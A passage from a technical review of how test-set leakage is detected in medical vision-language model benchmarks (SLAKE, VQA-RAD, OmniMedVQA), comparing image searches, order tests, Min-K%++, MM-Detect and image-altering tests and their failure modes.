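The abstract gives both figures for SLAKE but only the lower one for VQA-RAD, "< 0.9%", which makes the contrast look larger than it is. With the same encoder for both tests, SLAKE's rate is four to five times VQA-RAD's, though the paper's text describes the gap as one to two orders of magnitude. The VQA-RAD figures also count questions, unlike SLAKE's, so an image with several questions counts several times. In SLAKE, 247 of the 1,061 questions, or 23.3%, concern a flagged image.

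The paintings and photographs show that the detector does not flag just any picture. The closest painting was about eight times as far from its nearest PMC-OA figure as the B-16 threshold allows, and the closest photograph nearly four times as far. But these pictures are an easy test because they would not be expected to match journal figures. The detector is more likely to confuse two patients' scans, and testing for that requires scans that cannot be in the corpus. VQA-RAD comes closest to such a control, since its images come from MedPix. If none of its images are in PMC-OA, B-16 wrongly flags about 5% of radiology questions, not the 1% that the threshold was meant to allow.

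The way Xu, Wu and Ryu set the threshold can explain this. PMC-OA contains many kinds of medical figure, and figures of some kinds lie much closer together than figures of others. Suppose one figure in twenty is a frontal chest X-ray and these account for all the pairs below the threshold. Then 1% of the corpus falls below it, but 20% of the chest X-rays do, even if none of them is a copy. A threshold based only on X-rays of different patients would avoid this.

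It would not explain why SLAKE has so many more matches than VQA-RAD, since chest X-rays make up a larger share of VQA-RAD's images (34%) than of SLAKE's (28%). Perhaps SLAKE's images resemble journal figures more closely in contrast and framing. Articles about diagnostic software also often print examples from the public NIH set, so some PMC-OA figures would come from the same collection as SLAKE's X-rays.

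### What the flagged images showed

The two encoders together flagged 20 different SLAKE images, but both flagged the same image in only three cases. Xu, Wu and Ryu placed each of the 20 beside its nearest PMC-OA figure. Each pair consisted of two frontal chest X-rays or two horizontal CT slices of the chest or abdomen. In 19 pairs, differences in anatomy, side markers or dates showed that the images came from different patients. The remaining pair might be a true copy.

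Two PMC-OA figures were each the nearest neighbour of two different SLAKE images, which also suggests general resemblance. The possible copy involves one of these figures, and the other SLAKE image matched to it shows a different patient.

A stricter threshold would not have isolated the possible copy, because the closest pair, at a distance of 0.0124, showed different patients. The possible copy was next at 0.0128, tied with a third pair that also showed different patients.

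Xu, Wu and Ryu did the inspection themselves and note that it does not replace a radiologist's review. They examined only the flagged images, and a SLAKE scan that appears in an article as one panel of a larger figure, or with arrows drawn on it, could have differed too much from its copy to be flagged. The search covered only journal figures, so it could not show whether a model had trained on SLAKE's images in their original collections, the NIH X-rays and the Decathlon, which are certain to contain copies.

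An average SLAKE test image has 11 of the 1,061 questions, so one copied image would raise a model's score by about one point even if the model got all 11 right only because of the leak.

To see whether the similar figures helped the models, Xu, Wu and Ryu compared the log-probability that each model gave to the correct answers on the 247 flagged questions and on the other 814. A positive gap means that the model gave the correct answers higher probability on the flagged questions. Per word piece, the gaps were +0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL (about 31% more probability on average), +0.03 for LLaVA-OneVision, −0.14 for InternVL3 and −0.22 for CheXagent (about 20% less). The control, a general model from 2023 called BLIP-2, had a gap of +0.03.

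They concluded that any benefit was within the noise between models. The mixed signs of the gaps support this, but the test is rough. The 247 questions cover only about 20 images, so a few easy or difficult scans could produce gaps of this size or hide a real benefit. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest positive gap and was also the only model whose result on the audit's text-side test of SLAKE passed its checks. Log-probabilities do not convert directly into points of accuracy.

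Xu, Wu and Ryu recommend VQA-RAD as the safer test of general models. This is reasonable for a model trained on journal figures but not on VQA-RAD itself. It does not hold for models fine-tuned on VQA-RAD's official training set. Xu, Wu and Ryu also did not include MedPix in their search.

### Comparing gains on related and unrelated tests

Developers who know their own training data can check which tests share a source with it. Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedLVR* for a medical model they built by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their training corpus has about 1.2 million questions, each tied to a marked region of an image, from 30 public datasets. They sorted five outside tests by the origin of their images and found no shared source for VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA, MedXpertQA or the medical part of MMMU, a test based on exam questions. The fifth test, SLAKE, shares the Decathlon as a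 source, because they had trained on four parts of it.

They then compared how much the additional training had raised the score on each test.

| Test | Shared image source | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Yes | 63.7% | 66.4% | 2.7 points |
| VQA-RAD | None identified | 59.9% | 65.9% | 6.0 points |
| PMC-VQA | None identified | 49.0% | 53.6% | 4.6 points |
| MMMU, medical part | None identified | 46.4% | 56.6% | 10.2 points |
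| MedXpertQA | None identified | 22.5% | 24.3% | 1.8 points |

The average gain on the four tests without a known overlap was 5.65 points, about twice the gain on SLAKE. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that the overlap did not give the model a special advantage, but they concede that this comparison does not rule out copied images.

The comparison makes it unlikely that leakage explains the model's improvement as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about SLAKE itself. Gains on the four unrelated tests ranged from 1.8 to 10.2 points, so they do not show what the gain on SLAKE would have been without the overlap. The table would look the same if that gain had been 1.7 points and leakage had added one more. The average also depends heavily on MMMU, without which it falls to 4.1 points.

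SLAKE's gain could even be small because of earlier leakage. If Qwen2.5-VL had been trained on SLAKE's questions before the additional training, as the audit's text-side result suggests, its starting score would be too high and it would have less to gain. Comparing scores before and after the additional training can reveal only leakage that happened during it.

Xi and colleagues also argue that the images overlap little, because their four Decathlon parts cover the lung, pancreas, liver and colon, whereas SLAKE uses mainly head, neck and abdominal slices. But the pancreas, liver and colon are all in the abdomen, and 201 of SLAKE's 642 images are abdominal scans. The Decathlon also reused older collections, including LiTS for liver scans and BraTS for brain scans. The MedLVR corpus includes LiTS and a later edition of BraTS as separate datasets, so it may share more scans with SLAKE than the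 four Decathlon parts suggest.

Their questions differ from SLAKE's, so full leakage is unlikely, but image-only leakage is still possible. Comparing SLAKE's CT and MRI test images with the slices of the Decathlon scans in their corpus could settle this. Because the source of SLAKE's images is known, only a few collections need to be searched.

### Why scans of different people look like copies

Radiographers take chest X-rays in a few standard positions so that doctors can compare them. The images are grey, show the same organs in the same places and differ mostly in details such as the shape of the ribs or the position of a tube. Web captions rarely mention such details, so SigLIP places two frontal chest X-rays close together, much as CLIP did with two flowers of one species. Nearly every image in a radiology test set has many such lookalikes.

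Xu, Liu and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they pre-trained a model to decide whether a caption belonged to an image. After this pre-training on RGC and ROCO, the model scored 64.96% on VQA-RAD, slightly less than with no pre-training. Pre-training it to predict hidden words instead gave a score of 70.43%. The researchers suspect that radiology images are too similar to one another for the model to learn much from the matching task.

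An embedding search of medical images is therefore useful mainly for finding candidates, which someone then has to compare in detail.

Identifiers and hashes can save some of this work. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) split its images by patient where the source gave patient identifiers, and otherwise kept groups of near-identical images together. It then compared hashes of 6,849 images and found one overlap, a validation image that was also in a separate collection of new X-rays. Because two dissimilar images of one patient could still have ended up on different sides of the split, it also repeated an analysis without the test cases that most resembled a training image.

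## OmniMedVQA and tests for models whose training data cannot be searched

Searching for test images in a training corpus requires access to the corpus, and most developers do not release theirs. Without it, an auditor can examine only the model's answers and, if the developer has published the model itself, the probability it gives to each word.

Leakage is likely for OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark, because its images were public before the benchmark existed. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled it from 73 medical datasets. It has 118,010 images and 127,995 multiple-choice questions and covers 12 kinds of imaging, including X-rays, CT, eye photographs and microscope slides. They wrote question templates for each dataset, took the correct answer from the image's original label, and had GPT-3.5 reword the questions and invent the wrong options. A model trained on one of the source datasets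 may therefore have seen a test image with the label that gives its answer.

OmniMedVQA takes 55,443 of its images (47%) from RadImageNet, which is only 4% of that collection's 1.35 million scans. Another 1,036 images come from SIIM-ACR and are therefore NIH chest X-rays. A set of 426 scans draws on 17 collections, including part of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which is also a source for SLAKE. Some images may also occur twice within the benchmark, because six of its chest X-ray sets were compiled during the rush to collect COVID-19 images, when many such sets reused each other's images.

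This overlap did not obviously help medical models in 2024. Of the 12 models that Hu and colleagues tested, BLIP-2, a general model, scored highest at 50.7%. The best medical model, MedVInT, scored 41.5%, and guessing would have given 28.3%.

### Testing for the released order

In their June 2026 audit, Xu, Wu and Ryu searched for SLAKE's images and also ran three tests that require access only to the model. The first checks the model for traces of a benchmark's question order. Oren, Meister and colleagues introduced this test for text-only models in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023).

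The order of the questions in a benchmark file usually has no meaning, but a model that read the file in training may have learned which question follows which. The auditor computes the log-probability that the model gives to the whole file in its released order, then shuffles the questions and computes it again, many times. With 10,000 shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the released order) / 10,001

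If 19 of 10,000 shuffles are at least as likely as the released order, p is (19 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or about 0.002. The added 1s count the released order itself, so p cannot fall below about 0.0001.

Oren and colleagues checked the test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test detected every set that occurred ten or more times and none of the three that occurred once. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies. As a control, they also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical articles. The test flagged 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large exam benchmark, for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The order in those files probably has a pattern that a model can pick up without having seen them.

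Xu, Wu and Ryu applied the test to four general or medical models and to MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Their controls were BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have no documented training on medical questions. Besides SLAKE and VQA-RAD, they used PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images from textbooks, and a public copy of OmniMedVQA. They used 4,999 of the first 5,000 rows of that copy, leaving out one with a corrupt image.

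| Model | SLAKE | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 | 0.0001 |
| InternVL3 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 | 0.0001 |
| CheXagent | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.0001 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.443 | 0.002 | 0.120 | 0.0008 |
| MedGemma | No signal reported | No signal reported | No signal | 0.0028 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | No signal | 1.000 |
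| InstructBLIP (control) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 | Not tested |

LLaVA-OneVision showed a signal on PathVQA, but so did BLIP-2. Xu, Wu and Ryu therefore attribute it to the release order, which probably keeps questions from the same textbook picture together. When they put the questions in an effectively random order, by sorting on a hash of their identifiers, the signal disappeared for both models.

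On SLAKE, only Qwen2.5-VL showed a signal, which remained significant after correction for the 27 combinations of model and benchmark (corrected p = 0.0135). On the OmniMedVQA copy, all five medical and general models showed a signal, but BLIP-2 did not. MedGemma's result was no longer significant after the same correction (corrected p = 0.076).

### What the OmniMedVQA result does not prove

The public copy has only one split, labelled as training data. A developer who trained on it did nothing improper, so even proof that a model had trained on the copy would not show that a held-out test had leaked. The model's score on those questions would still be unreliable, which is why Xu, Wu and Ryu advise against using the copy to test models. The result also covers only 3.9% of OmniMedVQA's questions and does not show whether the models had seen the images or how much their scores rose.

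It is also doubtful that the models had seen the questions at all. Oren and colleagues rerun the model on every shuffled sequence, whereas Xu, Wu and Ryu saved one score per question and shuffled only the saved scores. The sum of those scores is the same in any order, so their measure must depend on where high and low scores fall in the file, though the paper gives no formula for it. Such a measure could detect clusters of easy questions, which are likely in a file assembled from dozens of datasets, even if the models had never seen them.

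In one of their checks, they sorted the OmniMedVQA questions by answer length, an order that presumably exists in no training file. The test again gave a signal for the same five models but not for BLIP-2. They take this as evidence that answer length does not explain the original signal. But it also means that the pattern they interpret as exposure can arise from an order that no model could have memorized.

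BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 suggests that the released order does affect its result, but in the opposite direction. If the order made no difference, p would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it would round to 1.000 in about one of every 2,000 tests. The second control, InstructBLIP, might have helped, but the audit did not run it on OmniMedVQA. On PathVQA the two controls disagreed, and an audit with InstructBLIP alone would have counted LLaVA-OneVision's signal as leakage.

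The original version of the test also has problems with vision-language models. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, trained two such models on the questions of two benchmarks and then tested for the released order. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 had a p-value of 0.926 before training and 0.927 to 0.935 after it. On MMStar, a general benchmark, Qwen2-VL already had a p-value of 0.006 before training, and the trained versions had values up to 0.009. The test thus missed real exposure on RealWorldQA and could not separate exposed from unexposed models on MMStar.

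A likely reason is that each image and question forms a separate example, and developers usually shuffle the examples when they tune a vision-language model. The model can therefore learn every answer without seeing the questions in their released order. The order test is better suited to files that entered a model's text pre-training whole.

### Examples that a model finds unusually easy

The audit's second test looks at single questions. It uses Min-K%++, a score that compares the probability of each word piece in the correct answer with what the model expected at that point. For a word piece with probability p, the normalized value is

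z = (log p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the word pieces that the model considered possible there. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values, with K = 20 in the audit. The idea is that a model finds even the hardest words of a memorized text unsurprising. Answers in medical benchmarks are often a single word, though, so the score may depend on one or two word pieces.

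Some answers are easy for every model, so Xu, Wu and Ryu subtracted the median score of the other models from each model's score. They flagged a model if this difference exceeded 100 on more than 5% of a benchmark's questions. On SLAKE, the difference exceeded 100 on 24% of the questions for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, with a maximum of about 3,400. All of these were closed questions, which have a short fixed answer such as "yes" or the name of an organ.

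The third test compares the 25 questions that are easiest for each model. If the same questions are unusually easy for two models, the models might have trained on the same data. Two independent lists from a benchmark of n questions would share 25²/n questions on average, which is 0.6 for SLAKE. The SLAKE lists of CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision were identical. Their lists shared 11 questions on PathVQA and 14 on VQA-RAD, where the order test had found nothing.

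Both signals weakened when Xu, Wu and Ryu added BLIP-2. In the enlarged group, BLIP-2 exceeded the limit on 19.8% of the SLAKE questions, compared with 19.2% for CheXagent and 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. All three models had the same 25 easiest questions. On VQA-RAD, BLIP-2 shared 21 of its 25 easiest questions with CheXagent. The researchers withdrew their earlier interpretation of the overlap as a sign of shared training data.

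The comparison failed because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 score far lower than the other models on SLAKE's closed questions. The audit first compared CheXagent with three models, including these two, so the median was low and the questions appeared remarkably easy for CheXagent. Adding BLIP-2, another high scorer, made the comparison group two high and two low models, which put the median halfway between the pairs. CheXagent's largest difference then dropped from 3,398 to 1,697, almost exactly half.

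The formula can produce such extreme scores without any memorization. If a model gives the correct answer a tiny probability ε and puts all the rest on one other word, z is about −1/√ε, which is about −3,200 when ε is one in ten million. A model could easily get such a score by putting nearly all its probability on a different wording of the answer, and some of the SLAKE answers at issue were Chinese words for yes and no written in Latin letters.

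A simulation in the same paper confirms that the comparison can raise false alarms. Xu, Wu and Ryu generated scores for 1,061 artificial questions and five models, none of which had seen the questions. The test flagged a high-scoring model on 30.7% of the questions. These false alarms appeared only when the group contained at least two low-scoring models.

On the OmniMedVQA copy, no model exceeded the limit on any question. This doesn't show that the models had not seen the questions. If five of the six had seen them, the median would come mostly from exposed models, and subtracting it would remove the effect that the test is meant to detect.

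### MM-Detect

Other tests don't use probabilities. They change a benchmark question slightly and check whether the model's accuracy falls. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) designed two such tests, together called MM-Detect, and applied them to nine open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

For multiple-choice questions, they shuffled the options so that the correct answer moved to a different position. For captions, they machine-translated each one into Chinese and back into English, hid one key word, gave the model the image, and had it fill in the word. In both tests, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model memorized the original wording or layout. They reported the overall change in accuracy and the share of questions that the model got right before the alteration and wrong after it.

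To check the method, Song and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on data that included 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 70%. Shuffling the answer options then lowered it by 2.1 to 3.4 points, but did not lower the accuracy of the uncontaminated version. About two thirds of the gain remained after the shuffle, so the drop is much smaller than the inflation from contamination. A contaminated model can memorize the text of the right answer as well as its position.

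Among the 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on ScienceQA, 5.3 points on training questions and 2.4 on test questions. The drop on test questions could well be chance. Of the 1,340 test questions, about 166 went from right to wrong and 134 from wrong to right, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Song and colleagues called any drop of 0.2 points or more minor leakage, although 0.2 points is only three test questions. The 5.3-point drop is too large to be chance, but it may reflect a general preference for options in certain positions.

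The method also missed a known case, InternVL2, whose developers had included ScienceQA in its tuning data. The model's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on the training questions and rose by 0.8 points on the test questions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that developers can defeat the option test by shuffling the options during training, and that a model may answer the altered question correctly because it has learned the subject.

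They also tried to find out whether test questions had leaked into the text pre-training of the language models inside several vision-language models. They gave these language models the MMStar questions without the images and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Llama 2 got 25.6% right, and 44.8% when it had to answer. They took this as a sign of contamination, but guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, and general knowledge or clues in the wording could explain the rest.

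### Changing the image so that the answer changes

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Park and colleagues alter the picture instead of the text. For example, if a question asks for the speed limit in a photograph where the sign shows 35, they produce a nearly identical photograph where the sign shows 45. A model that reads the sign will get both right, while a model that memorized the original answer will probably still answer 35.

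They first pick one of the wrong options at random as the new answer. GPT-4o then uses the question and both answers to write a detailed description of a picture in which that option is correct. An image generator draws this picture while following the outlines of the original, so that the composition stays the same. Finally, people discard every new picture whose question no longer has one clear answer. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar.

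The new pictures often show the relevant detail more clearly, so a model that has not seen the benchmark should do at least as well on them. Park and colleagues treat any fall in accuracy as a sign of contamination. They trained models on the benchmarks for one to three passes, using several methods. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on changed images | Difference |
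|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, not contaminated | MMStar | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, three passes over the test | MMStar | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, not contaminated | MMStar | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, three passes over the test | MMStar | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, not contaminated | RealWorldQA | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, test mixed into 665,000 tuning examples | RealWorldQA | 51.8% | 50.0% | −1.8 |

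The contaminated models' accuracy fell in all of these settings, including when the researchers had reworded the questions before training on them. It also fell when they used real pairs of photographs instead of generated ones. The filtering doesn't require human reviewers. When OpenAI's o3 did it, it kept 294 of the RealWorldQA pictures, 253 of which the human reviewers had also kept, and the results led to the same conclusion.

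The last row of the table is the closest to accidental leakage and provides the weakest evidence. The test questions were a tiny part of the tuning data, the model saw them once, and its score on the original images did not rise. The drop of 1.8 points is eight questions out of 440, which could be chance. The effect is clearer when compared with the uncontaminated model's gain of 4.3 points, but someone auditing a model with secret training data would not have that comparison.

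A test that treats only a drop as suspicious can also miss moderate leakage when the changed pictures are much easier. LLaVA-1.5 gained 31.5 points on MMStar without contamination. If memorization had reduced that gain by 25 points, the model would still have gained 6.5 and passed the test.

False alarms are harder to rule out. Park and colleagues ran the test on four more models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none did worse on the changed pictures, but the researchers had to assume that these models had not seen the benchmarks. The method also works only for questions whose answer depends on the picture, and the generator must be able to draw the new answer correctly. Using it on SLAKE would require altering scans, for example to show a pneumothorax in a healthy lung, and having a radiologist check the results.

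### Requirements and failures of each test

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result can show | How the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released order | Probabilities from the model, and a benchmark in random order | The model read the file in sequence, probably several times | Misses shuffled or single exposures; gives false alarms on files with an ordered structure |
| Min-K%++ compared with other models | Probabilities from several similar models | Some questions are unusually easy for one model | Gives false alarms when the models' scores differ in scale; misses leaks that most of the models share |
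| Overlap of the easiest questions | Probabilities from several models | Two models find the same questions easy | Gives false alarms when some questions are easy for any model |
| MM-Detect | Answers only | The model depends on the original option order or wording | Misses models that remember the answer's text or trained on shuffled options; confuses position bias with memory |
| Changed images | Answers, an image generator and a check of the new pictures | The model gives remembered answers instead of reading the image | May miss light exposure; works only if a changed picture can change the answer |

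The first three tests need probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, so an outside auditor of a closed model can often use only the last two. None of the tests measures inflation directly, and they would not reliably detect image-only leakage because they all check for memory of the questions or answers.

A control model can show that a signal is false, as BLIP-2 did for PathVQA and for both Min-K%++ comparisons. If the control shows no signal, that is weaker evidence that a suspected leak is real, because the control may differ from the tested models in other ways. BLIP-2 is older and smaller than most of them, and different questions may be easy for it. It cannot have been trained on OmniMedVQA's questions, which appeared a year after its release, but it could have been trained on SLAKE, PathVQA or VQA-RAD, which were public before 2023. For those three datasets, its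 value as a control depends on what its developers documented about its training.

An auditor can also deliberately train a model on the benchmark, as Oren et al., Song et al. and Park et al. did, to see whether a test detects a known leak. The June 2026 audit had no such model, so it could show which of its signals were false, but not how often its order test would miss a medical benchmark that a model had been trained on.
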